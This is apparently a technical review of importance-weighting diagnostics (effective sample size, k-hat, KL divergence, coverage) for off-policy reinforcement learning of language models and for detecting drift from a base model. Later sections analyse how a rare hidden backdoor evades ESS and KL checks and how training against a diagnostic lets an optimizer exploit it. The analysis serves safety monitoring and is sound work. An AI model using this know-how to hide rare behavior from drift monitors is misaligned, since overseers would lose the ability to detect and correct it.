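Even when both copies have the same parameters, the weights are not exactly 1, because the software that writes the answers rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems with external tools, in answers of up to 12,288 tokens. With no lag, the effective sample size (ESS) was 55% of the number of answers. They attribute such shortfalls to differences between the two systems and to the limited number of answers. If the log weights are normal, 55% corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.3 nats for a whole answer. Anyone using the ESS as an alarm for long answers therefore has to measure this background level first.

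### Weights for tokens and for whole answers

Both Huang and colleagues and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues multiply the ratios of all tokens in an answer to get one weight for that answer. Li, Zhou and Lan instead treat each token as a separate draw with its own ratio, as does *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026).

Token-level ESS and answer-level ESS are not comparable. In the toy language model with 500 two-way token choices, the ESS is 99% of the number of tokens but only 0.7% of the number of answers. A token-level ESS of one half means that 1 + χ² is 2 for a single token. If the tokens were independent, 1 + χ² would be about 10³⁰ for a 100-token answer, and no realistic number of samples would be enough to reweight whole answers.

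Token weights stay moderate because they ignore the preceding tokens, but ignoring those tokens biases the update. Li, Zhou and Lan measured how much this matters. In one experiment, the sampler had up-to-date parameters but used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise. Its log probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 nats per token, and over a long answer the differences added up to 8.9 nats. By the exponential rule, reweighting whole answers would take thousands of draws, since e^8.9 is about 7,300.

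Training nevertheless went well with a simple correction called score centering. An update moves the parameters along each token's gradient, the direction that makes the token more likely. Score centering subtracts the average gradient over all the tokens the sampler might have written at that point. The remaining bias was no larger than the random noise in the update. The model with 0.6 billion parameters reached a final accuracy of 46.5%, the same as with fresh, full-precision answers.

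When the mismatch came from old parameters, the total log ratio for an answer grew by about 0.7 nats per step. Around step 12 it reached the size that had done no harm with 8-bit arithmetic, but this time the models trained with score centering began to diverge from normal training. Their accuracy at step 40 was 12.2%.

Li, Zhou and Lan explain the difference by a feedback loop. Rounding errors stay about the same whatever the model learns. With an outdated sampler, the bias in one update moves the model further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. As evidence, they report that score centering moved the parameters further than importance weighting did, and that this gap grew faster than linearly with the amount of training in all six of their fits. The same KL divergence can therefore come from scattered rounding errors or from a consistent change in one direction.

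### Did a falling effective sample size warn of collapse?

Huang and colleagues claim that a collapsing ESS reliably predicts a collapse in training. In their main example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, using batches of 512 answers that were up to 10 updates old. The ESS declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampler and the current model then rose sharply, and both the reward and the accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply. A smaller model showed the same sequence on grade-school word problems with a lag of up to 12 updates.

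The evidence consists of training curves. Huang and colleagues report that ESS stayed healthy in stable runs, but they do not set an alarm threshold in advance or count how often it would have been wrong. Their results support a link between ESS and collapse, but they do not show how reliably ESS would warn of collapse in a new model.

The formulas also partly predict this order of events. For normal log weights, the whole-answer ESS falls to 1% at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.0023 nats per token, which would hardly be visible on a chart scaled to show the KL divergence exploding. By the time the divergence is large, the ESS has little room left to fall. An ESS computed from 64 answers, the batch size for the word problems, cannot indicate a log(1 + χ²) above 4.2 nats. The ESS may therefore give an earlier warning because it is more sensitive to small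 drift, even if it adds no information to a precise KL measurement.

At the token level, this advantage largely disappears for small changes. Li, Zhou and Lan show that when the current model is close to the sampler, both divergences grow with the square of the parameter change, and χ² is about twice the KL divergence. An ESS of 90% then corresponds to roughly 0.05 nats per token. The two divergences depart from this ratio only when a few tokens change much more than the rest.

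This happened in their experiments on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave it arithmetic puzzles in which one has to reach a target number, with 64 puzzles and eight answers to each per step, and repeated every run three times. In the runs with importance weights, the token-level ESS fell below one half at step 11, when the average log ratio was −0.15 nats per token. For normally distributed log ratios, it would have reached one half only at −0.35 nats, which was the average at step 14. (The average here is over the sampler's tokens, so its size is the reverse divergence D(μ‖ν). For normal log weights the two directions are equal.)

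At 0.15 nats, the normal formula gives an ESS of 74%. The measured value was lower because a small share of the tokens had most of the change, which, as in the backdoor example, can't be seen from the average log ratio. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had a similar pattern at step 40, when 11% of the tokens had lost more than half their probability, compared with the 28% expected from a normal distribution with the same average.

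Li, Zhou and Lan measured the damage by comparing each model with one trained on fresh answers. They divided the KL divergence between the two by the divergence between two models trained independently on fresh answers. For importance weighting on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this ratio was 1.4 at step 10, 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. Accuracy fell from 33.4% before training to 0.5% at step 40, while training on fresh answers raised it to 57.6%.

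They conclude that the deviation began at the step where the ESS crossed one half. But they saved these models only every five steps, so the deviation could have begun at any point between steps 10 and 15. This range includes step 14, where the normal formula puts the crossing. One half was a sensible alarm level for this model, but the experiment does not locate the threshold precisely or show that it applies to other models.

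### What capped weights hide

Most training methods limit extreme weights before using them, either by capping them (truncation) or by removing tokens or answers with extreme weights from the update (masking). Both prevent a single answer from dominating, but they also make the ESS look better if it is calculated afterwards.

Suppose a batch has 64 answers, one with a weight of 500 and the others with a weight of 0.5. The ESS is 1.1. Capping the weights at 8 raises the ESS to 20, and capping them at 2 raises it to 57. An ESS of 57 out of 64 would make the two models look almost the same, although the current model is 500 times more likely than the sampler to give one of the sampled answers.

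Capping the weights can raise the ESS even when no single extreme answer dominates. For the toy language model, with its log weights treated as normal, a cap of 8 raises the ESS of a very large sample from 0.7% to 14% of the number of answers. The cap also removes about 41% of the total weight, lowering the average weight from 1 to 0.59. The average of the capped weights can therefore reveal this loss, which the ESS does not show.

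Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by using capped weights in the update and uncapped weights for the ESS. Li, Zhou and Lan later tested this method as a competitor, but the version they describe calculates its adjustment from the capped weights, so it adapts much less. It divides the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by the square root of the average squared weight. In the toy example with a cap of 8, this lowers the learning rate to 64% of normal. The original rule would lower it to 17%, given the ESS of about 30 that 1,000 answers typically give. Li, Zhou and Lan report that the method reached 42.6% accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.3% for fresh answers. That result may therefore be poor evidence of how well the original method works.

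Capping also has a drawback for learning, because it reduces the influence of the tokens on which the current model has moved furthest from the sampler. Under the cap of 2 that Li, Zhou and Lan use for token weights, a token whose probability has risen tenfold counts as if it had only doubled. Someone looking for drift would most want to examine these same tokens.

Huang and colleagues compared ways to limit importance ratios on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a lag of up to 12 updates. They tried capping and masking, with limits of 2 and 8, on token ratios, whole-answer ratios and the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, which adjusts for length. Capping whole-answer ratios at 8 delayed collapse the longest, but no method reliably prevented it. Masking by whole-answer ratio removed nearly every answer, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from.

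### Smaller steps and fresher answers

If a low ESS means that an update depends on a few answers, it is natural to take a smaller step. Huang and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the square root of the current ESS divided by its background level, so the learning rate halves when the ESS falls to a quarter of that level. They borrow the square root from a common rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size, treating the ESS as the true batch size.

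Their method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), has a second part. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward for the same prompt, because this reduces noise without changing the expected update. They derive the baseline b that minimizes the variance for weighted answers:

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ is an answer's weight, Rᵢ its reward and ‖gᵢ‖ the length of its gradient. Answers that combine a large weight with a large gradient contribute most of the noise, so their rewards count most in the baseline.

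| Task | Accuracy before training | Fresh answers only | VCPO with older answers | GPU-hours, fresh answers | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| Mathematics with tools | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

VCPO matched ordinary training on all three tasks in less computing time, and it remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old. On competition mathematics, each of its two parts improved on plain truncation, and using both worked best.

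Part of the benefit may come from taking smaller steps. In another test, Huang and colleagues set the learning rate to a tenth its usual value throughout. This also made training more stable, with an ESS similar to VCPO's, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. The comparison suggests that the ESS is useful for deciding when to lower the learning rate. It also shows that a high ESS is not evidence that a model is learning well.

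A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model was less successful. With a coefficient of 0.001, training on the word problems still collapsed eventually, and the best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. This was the only coefficient tested, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse, perhaps while hindering learning more.

Li, Zhou and Lan refresh the sampler whenever the token-level ESS falls below one half, copying the current model's parameters to it and so resetting the lag to zero. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding this rule to importance weighting reduced the deviation at step 40 from 115 times the normal level to 2.6 times. Average accuracy rose from 0.5% to 36.6%, but one of the three runs still collapsed.

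Their full method also uses a version of score centering and drops tokens from the update when their ratios move too far from 1. With the same refresh rule, it reached 51.9%, close to the 57.6% for fresh answers, and needed only one refresh per run. Without the refresh rule, two of the three runs fell below the untrained model's accuracy.

These results show that refreshing the sampler helps. They are weaker evidence that the ESS is the best way to time the refreshes, because the study did not run a fixed schedule with the same number of refreshes. In a separate test, the sampler received new parameters after every step, and answers were at most four versions old. Plain importance weighting reached 52.9% in a single run of that test, without any ESS rule. The 8-billion-parameter model did not have the collapse that made the rule valuable on the smaller model, and importance weighting scored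 51.0% without the rule and 50.4% with it, again in one run each.

### Changing the weights themselves

The ESS can also control how strongly the weights affect an update. Fakoor and colleagues adapted P3O, a method that Fakoor and two coauthors had introduced in 2019 for video games and simulated robots. Let e be the token-level ESS divided by the number of tokens. P3O caps every token's weight at e and adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the sampler, with coefficient 1 − e, so a lower ESS means a tighter cap and a stronger penalty. If all the ratios equal 1, then e is 1, the cap has no effect, the penalty disappears, and P3O gives the same update as ordinary training on fresh answers.

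The aim is to avoid choosing a fixed limit in advance, because the right limit depends on the model, the task and the age of the answers. The popular method GRPO, which judges each answer by comparing its reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, sets such a limit and ignores a token once its ratio has passed it in the direction that the reward favors.

P3O had its clearest success with an 8-billion-parameter model and an 8-bit sampler. P3O and GRPO both reached a peak reward of about 0.55 at step 16. From step 22, GRPO's reward was below its starting value, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 until step 35. Before training, the model solved 7.7% of problems per attempt on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. At step 30, it solved 17.3% when trained with P3O and 0.2% when trained with GRPO.

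With older answers the difference was smaller. Fakoor and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on word problems, using answers up to 10 model versions old. GRPO, here with an added correction for old answers, was ahead midway through training, but P3O finished with a reward of 0.61 compared with GRPO's 0.51. On another 4-billion-parameter model, P3O scored between GRPO with its best fixed limit and GRPO with its worst on every benchmark. This fits the claim that P3O saves tuning, but does not show that P3O outperforms GRPO with a well-tuned limit.

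All these results come from single runs, and P3O changes both the cap and the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the ESS contributes. An extension that added a second ESS to measure distance from the model at the start of each iteration did worse. Its reward reached 0.67 and then fell to 0.01 by step 24, and Fakoor and colleagues did not find the cause.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues use whole-answer weights and reduce their spread by tempering, which means raising every weight to a power α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at α = 0 all answers count equally. For each prompt, their method TETPO picks the largest α that keeps the ESS above a chosen share of the answers. Such an α always exists because the ESS equals the number of answers at α = 0 and can only fall as α rises.

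Tempered weights have an exact meaning. Up to a constant, ρ^α is the importance weight for the distribution proportional to

μ(x)^(1−α) · ν(x)^α,

which lies between the sampler and the current model. TETPO therefore gives up on averages under the current model when these would be too noisy, and aims for a distribution closer to the sampler. For normal log weights with KL divergence D, tempering changes the limiting ESS share from exp(−2D) to exp(−2α²D). The KL divergence of the intermediate distribution from the sampler is α²D. With a target of one half, this is always about 0.35 nats, however far the current model has moved.

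After tempering, the ESS stays near its target even if the drift is enormous, so it no longer reveals large drift. The exponent α can be used instead, because it shrinks as drift grows. With the same target, α is 0.37 when D is 2.5 nats and 0.12 when D is 25 nats. Unlike the raw ESS, α has no fixed limit set by the number of answers, because doubling every log weight halves α once tempering has begun. But α still depends only on the sampled answers, and it will be noisy with a few answers per prompt.

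With a lag of 32 updates, TETPO had the highest average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks on both models that Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested. It scored 44.4% on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 42.3% for the next best method, and 18.5% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, against 16.2% for the next best. These are averages over three runs. The main comparison includes neither VCPO nor a fixed exponent, so it does not show whether adjusting α to the ESS is better than tempering by a constant amount.

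The ESS determines the variance of the rescaled weights, so a target share of κ keeps that variance at or below 1/κ − 1, regardless of drift. This prevents one answer from dominating, but training can still go badly if the answers are out of date or miss much of what the current model does.

Rankings of these methods vary widely between studies. M2PO, which drops the tokens with the most extreme ratios, was the next best method in TETPO's test on the Qwen3 model. Huang and colleagues found that it collapsed at a lag of only 12, sometimes because it dropped nearly every token. In tests by Li, Zhou and Lan, its final accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model was zero. Huang and colleagues suspect that M2PO performs worse when a batch mixes answers of different ages. The optimizer, learning rate and task also differed between studies, so a gain of two percentage points in one set-up gives little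 reason to expect the same gain in another.

### Collapses that the sampler's answers did not reveal

In one experiment, Fakoor and colleagues changed the sampler's temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is. The software recorded each token's probability before this adjustment, so the ratios described a distribution the sampler was no longer using, and the ESS could not reflect the mismatch. At a temperature of 1.2, GRPO collapsed and P3O did not. At 0.6, both collapsed. P3O's success at 1.2 therefore can't be due to the ESS reflecting the change in temperature. An ESS is meaningful only if the recorded probabilities are the ones used to sample the answers.

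The failures that Li, Zhou and Lan examined are harder to avoid, since their probabilities were correct. In the two collapsed runs of their full method without the refresh rule, the models gave answers of only about 26 tokens. In the collapsed run of importance weighting with the refresh rule, the model wrote until it reached the length limit. In all three runs, the usual check did not detect the collapse. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a normally trained model, at points in answers that the initial model wrote. The KL divergence there stayed as low as in successful runs, because the new behavior began at points that the initial model's answers rarely reach.

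The change was detectable in the current model's own answers. Li, Zhou and Lan drew 256 answers from each trained model and calculated its KL divergence from the initial model. They then measured the share of that divergence that came from tokens the initial model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000. Without the refresh rule, this share rose from at most 14% to about 90% at the two collapses. With the rule, it never exceeded 11%.

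Across all the saved 1.7-billion-parameter models, the new measure was only modestly better than the usual check at ranking models by how far their accuracy had fallen below its starting level, with a rank correlation of 0.80 versus 0.74. Its advantage was in the collapses that the usual check had missed. The measure is also simple to apply to an original base model, since it requires only the trained model's answers and the probabilities both models give each token.

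## Using the diagnostics to detect drift from a base model

Because answers from the original model can fail to reveal a collapse, a check for drift should sample both models.

### Measurements from both sides

We start with prompts like those the model will receive in use. We draw n answers from the base model and m from the optimized model, then score every answer under both models to get its log weight, log ρ. Because both models receive the same prompts, we can use the weights for all prompts in one calculation.

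The base answers give the effective sample size (ESS), the largest weight's share of the total, k-hat, and the average weight, which should be close to 1. The optimized answers give the mean and standard deviation of log ρ and the share of answers with ρ ≥ M. The mean estimates D(ν‖μ), and the share estimates the coverage at M.

A sensible value for M is the number of base answers that people have already examined, for example in safety tests. If a share c of the optimized answers have weights of at least M, then M base answers will contain at most c such answers on average, so the examiners may well have seen none. The examples below assume 10,000 examined answers, so the cutoff is a log weight of 9.2.

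The table shows what to expect from 10,000 base answers and 1,000 optimized answers in three cases. The first is the toy language model with 500 slightly shifted two-way token choices. In the second, training raises the frequency of the hidden backdoor from one answer in a billion to one in a hundred. In the third, the optimized model opens 99.9% of its answers with a harmless greeting that the base model writes about once in 500 million answers, and nothing else changes.

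| Reading | Small token changes | Hidden backdoor | Fixed greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS, base answers | about 180 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest weight's share | about 4% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| k-hat | about 0.8 | no tail to fit | no tail to fit |
| Average weight | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Mean of log ρ, optimized answers | 2.5 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of log ρ | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| Share with ρ ≥ 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 99.9% |

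The base answers almost never include a backdoored one, so their ESS is perfect. Among 1,000 optimized answers, about ten have a log weight of 16.1, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 23,000. The average log weight is 0.15 nats with a standard error of 0.05, which would be easy to dismiss on its own. The standard deviation of 1.6 nats is more informative, because it would be √(2D), or 0.55 nats, if the log weights were normally distributed. The larger value suggests that a few answers account for most of the change.

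The toy model gives the opposite pattern. Its base answers trigger every alarm, but only about one optimized answer in a thousand is above the cutoff, meaning that it is more than 10,000 times as likely as it was under the base model. Reweighting is unreliable here because many small changes add up.

The greeting case also has a perfect ESS, because all the base answers lack the greeting and so have the same tiny weight. In the base samples, the problem shows up only in the average weight, which is 0.001 instead of 1. The average weight detects large omissions more reliably than small ones. If ordinary weights vary enough to halve the ESS, the average of 10,000 weights has a standard error of 0.01, which would hide the missing 1% in the backdoor case.

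### What base answers can prove

The weights are exact, so a low ESS on base answers means that the two models assign very different relative probabilities to some of those answers. A high k-hat alone is weaker evidence, because the shape of a generalized Pareto tail does not depend on its scale. Weights between 0.99 and 1.01 can have the same k-hat as weights between 0 and 1,000. If k-hat is high but the ESS is close to n, the differences between the two models' probabilities may be only rounding errors.

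Phan and colleagues estimate drift with the KL divergence of the normalized weights from equal weights. On average, this estimate exceeds D(ν‖μ) by at most log 2, so a high average puts a lower bound on drift. If the average over many sets of base answers is 5 nats, the true divergence is at least 4.3 nats, but a low average does not give an upper bound.

This asymmetry affects any estimator that makes no assumptions about the distributions. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that no such estimator can guarantee a lower bound on the KL divergence above log N if it has only N samples from the base, even if it has complete knowledge of the target distribution.

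The proof compares the base distribution with a mixture that draws from the target with probability 1/N and from the base otherwise. The mixture gives every output at least 1/N of its target probability, so the target's KL divergence from the mixture is at most log N. However, with probability at least ¼, N draws from the mixture all come from the base and are indistinguishable from ordinary base draws. A method that gives a reliable lower limit on the divergence for the mixture must therefore keep that limit at or below log N for the base distribution too.

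Adding samples from the target is not enough to remove the restriction. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit of log n for someone who has n samples from each distribution but no probabilities, such as an outsider who collects the text of both models' answers.

The restriction disappears once we can score the optimized answers under both models. The coverage bound of Chen and colleagues, rearranged, gives

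D(ν‖μ) ≥ Cov_M · (log M − 1).

Suppose 100 answers from the model with the greeting all have log weights of about 20. We can then be 95% confident that at least 97% of all its answers do, so D is at least about 18 nats. Without probabilities, the limit for 100 samples would be 4.6 nats.

### Estimating the KL divergence from optimized answers

Amini and colleagues measured the noise in the average of log ρ over optimized answers from a small real model. They trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. The trained model's KL divergence from its starting point was 6.76 nats. With one answer per prompt, the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16.

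If that figure refers to the average over all 512 prompts, a single answer's log weight has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. Normally distributed log weights with the same divergence would have a standard deviation of 3.7. The simple formula seems to describe a real language model well in this case, though a few answers could still have extreme log weights.

Replacing each sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. This roughly halves the variance and therefore the number of answers needed. The exact KL divergence is also never negative, and computing it takes little extra work because both models already calculate a probability for every possible next token.

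John Schulman's popular alternative performed much worse. It adds 1/ρ − 1 to each log weight. This term averages zero under ν when ν can produce everything μ can, and it keeps the estimate from going negative. In the experiment, the estimator gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The variance of 1/ρ under ν is the chi-square divergence in the opposite direction, χ²(μ‖ν), which is huge if training has almost eliminated something the base model often did. Amini and colleagues traced the extreme values to negative reviews, which the base model wrote readily and the trained model rarely did.

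The exact next-token calculation can also detect rare behavior that never appears in the samples. If the first token decides whether an answer contains the backdoor, the KL divergence at that position is 0.151 nats. The next-token probabilities would also show which token had become ten million times more likely.

This works only if the samples reach the point where the behaviors separate. If backdoored answers begin with a word that 1% of ordinary answers also begin with, the first position contributes 0.004 nats to the divergence, and the rest comes later, in the 2% of optimized answers that begin with that word. The exact calculation should supplement the raw log weights, which we still need for the standard deviation and the coverage.

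### Answers that the base model cannot give

If ν can produce an answer that has probability zero under μ, that answer's weight is infinite. To account for such answers, Block and Shetty's definition of a divergence adds their total probability under ν, multiplied by the slope of f at infinity. This slope is infinite for KL and chi-square, so both divergences are infinite even if that probability is tiny. Total variation stays finite because its slope is finite.

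In practice, infinite weights usually come from sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. Suppose the base model's cutoff excludes one in a thousand of the tokens that the optimized model chooses. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one excluded token. The KL divergence is infinite even if the excluded tokens only just missed the cutoff.

We can compare the models themselves by sampling and scoring both without the cutoff. If we instead want to compare the systems as people use them, we can keep the cutoff and report the share of answers with infinite weight separately. These answers count towards the coverage at every M, so the coverage remains meaningful when the average log weight does not. Dropping them from the average would remove the clearest evidence of drift.

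### What a clean sample rules out

Even if all m answers sampled from the optimized model have weights below M, the model may still sometimes give answers with weights of M or more. If the true share of such answers is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. The 95% upper limit on the share is therefore about 3/m, or 0.3% for 1,000 answers. At that limit, a million conversations would include about 3,000 answers that the base model would almost never give. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers, all with weights below M.

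A sample that does contain such answers gives a range. Ten out of 1,000 imply a true share between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%.

These limits assume independent draws from the relevant mixture of prompts. Suppose the model always inserts the backdoor for one prompt in a hundred and never for the others. A test with 100 answers to each of ten prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, whereas a test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly find it. New prompts are therefore usually more useful than extra answers to old ones for detecting rare behavior. If the behavior depends on a phrase that no test prompt contains, neither model's answers will reveal it.

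A clean sample puts no such limit on the KL divergence, because an unseen 0.3% of answers can have arbitrarily large log weights. The sample bounds how often the optimized model gives answers that are very unlikely under the base model, but not how unlikely those answers are.

### Reading the results together

In this table, "above M" means a weight of at least M, and D is the average log weight of the optimized answers.

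| Base answers | Optimized answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ESS near n, average weight near 1 | D and spread near 0, none above M | No drift found; at most 3/m of answers are above M, with 95% confidence |
| ESS near n, average weight near 1 | Small D, wide spread, a few above M | A rare new behavior; read those answers |
| ESS near n, average weight far below 1 | Many above M | The base sample has missed a common new behavior or a fixed phrase |
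| Low ESS, high k-hat | Moderate D, spread near √(2D), few above M | Many small changes; reweighting is unreliable |
| Low ESS, high k-hat | Large D, many above M | Large drift; tests of the base model say little about the new one |
| Low ESS, low k-hat | Spread well below √(2D), none above M | Weights with an upper limit, as in best-of-n selection |
| ESS near n, high k-hat | D near 0, none above M | Tiny differences with a heavy tail, perhaps rounding errors |
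| One weight far above M | None above M | Probably a scoring error |

The last row follows from the importance-sampling identity. Suppose one of 10,000 base answers has a weight of 10 million, while none of 1,000 optimized answers comes close. At most about 0.3% of the optimized model's answers can have such weights, so the base model gives them with probability at most about 0.003/10⁷. The chance of seeing even one in 10,000 base answers is then at most about three in a million. A mistake, such as tokenizing the text differently when scoring it, is a far more likely explanation.

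### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

One objection to these diagnostics is that they measure drift, while people are worried about harm. The backdoor could be disastrous but adds only 0.15 nats, far less than the harmless greeting, which adds 20.

Even apart from safety, KL divergence can be a poor guide to what people notice. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization with several methods, and measured unintended change by estimated KL divergence and average answer length. Some methods nearly doubled the length to reach the same rate of preferred answers as the paper's own method, but estimated KL divergence did not reflect the large differences in length.

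This is unsurprising. If answer lengths follow an exponential distribution and training changes only how soon the model stops, doubling the average length adds just 0.31 nats of KL divergence, though a reader would notice the change at once. The paper presents its comparison mainly in plots. Length is the only salient attribute it tests, so it doesn't show how well KL divergence tracks tone, honesty or willingness to help with dangerous requests.

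The objection is correct that a drift measure cannot replace judgment about the answers. A drift alarm is still useful because it shows where evidence from the base model no longer applies. The new answers may be safe, but tests that included none of them provide no evidence of that.

After an alarm, we can find which part of an answer accounts for the total log weight, since log weights add up over tokens. For the greeting, the opening words contribute 20 nats and the rest contributes almost nothing. We can then score the rest of each answer with the greeting already in place. Without this step, the coverage measure could not distinguish backdoored answers from ordinary ones, because the greeting would put them all above M.

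When the change is less obvious, someone has to read the answers with the largest weights, describe what they have in common, and look for that feature in the base answers. This check is needed because a high weight belongs to an exact string of words, and the base model may often express the same content in other words. If the flagged answers all refuse a request politely and 5% of base answers also do so, the optimized model can make such refusals at most 20 times more common. If none of 10,000 base answers has the feature, its base rate is probably below 0.03%, and the old tests are of little help.

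The reply is weaker when nobody has tested the base model well, because there is little evidence to lose. A low drift reading also doesn't rule out faults inherited from the base model. If the base model often gives dangerous advice, an optimized model that stays close to it will too.

### Which thresholds have support

The limit of 3/m follows from elementary probability, although the 95% confidence level is a convention. The cutoff M has a clear meaning if it equals the number of base answers examined. The acceptable amount of coverage above M depends on the possible harm. One percent may be tolerable for odd phrasing but not for backdoors.

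Theory and simulations support the k-hat thresholds for judging whether importance sampling is reliable. Vehtari and colleagues found that ordinary, truncated and Pareto-smoothed importance sampling all work well when k-hat is below ⅓. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the current limit, which never exceeds 0.7, to judge whether reweighted draws are reliable enough to predict data from a group left out of the fit. Neither paper shows that 0.7 separates acceptable from unacceptable drift in a language model.

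Vehtari and colleagues also suggest calculating k-hat for the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest. For drift, this could show whether a particular estimate, such as average answer length, depends on a heavy tail. If no sampled base answer contains the behavior being measured, every product is zero and k-hat can't be calculated.

The threshold of 0.01 for the largest weight's share has less support, because Chatterjee and Diaconis give the number as an example. The alarm level of one half for the token-level ESS comes from a few training runs and doesn't apply to whole answers.

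A fixed KL limit has no general justification either, as the greeting and the backdoor show. Comparing each reading with the background level for two copies of the same model is more defensible. Readings above that level are evidence of a real change in the model, and the coverage indicates how many answers the change affects.

### Training against the diagnostic

A diagnostic becomes less reliable once a developer uses it as a training target. Gui and colleagues warn that errors in an estimated KL divergence matter most then, because training "may let the optimizer exploit mis-estimation". Best-of-n selection avoids the problem because it limits every weight without estimating the divergence.

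Less noisy estimates help with ordinary KL penalties. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a plain estimate of the KL gradient and 18 with their less noisy one, using penalties of different strengths. The less noisy estimate produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence, and 95% of those with divergences below 5 nats.

Even a perfect estimate would not solve the backdoor problem. In the reward-tilted model, the optimum of training with a KL penalty, log weights increase linearly with reward. At a penalty of β per nat, a behavior becomes ten million times more likely relative to ordinary answers if its reward is about 16β higher. With β at 0.05, a difference of 0.8 is enough. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of answer by that much, training can make this change with a total KL divergence of only 0.15 nats.

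Penalizing a low ESS on base answers would be worse. Answers outside the sample don't affect the penalty, so training could keep the weights of common answers equal and move probability to answers that the base model almost never gives. Gui and colleagues saw a related effect with a training objective that fixed only the ratio between the probabilities of a good and a bad sampled answer. The model could satisfy it by making both answers less likely, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

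A penalty on coverage would address rare behavior more directly. Rewording the behavior would not avoid the penalty, because the behavior's total probability under ν divided by its total under μ equals the average weight of the base answers that show it. If M is 10,000 and the base model shows a behavior once in a billion answers, the behavior cannot become more common than once in 100,000 answers unless some of the answers that show it have weights above M. But the penalty can only act on behavior that appears in the training batch, and a batch of 1,000 answers will usually contain no example of a behavior that occurs in well under 0.1% of answers.

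Measurements made after training are safer if the answers are new. The average log weight of fresh answers is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, even if training used the same quantity as a penalty. Using these estimates to choose among saved versions of a model brings the bias back. If 20 versions have the same true divergence and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07 nats, the lowest estimate is about 0.13 nats too low on average. The chosen version therefore needs another measurement with new answers, preferably to prompts not used in training or selection.
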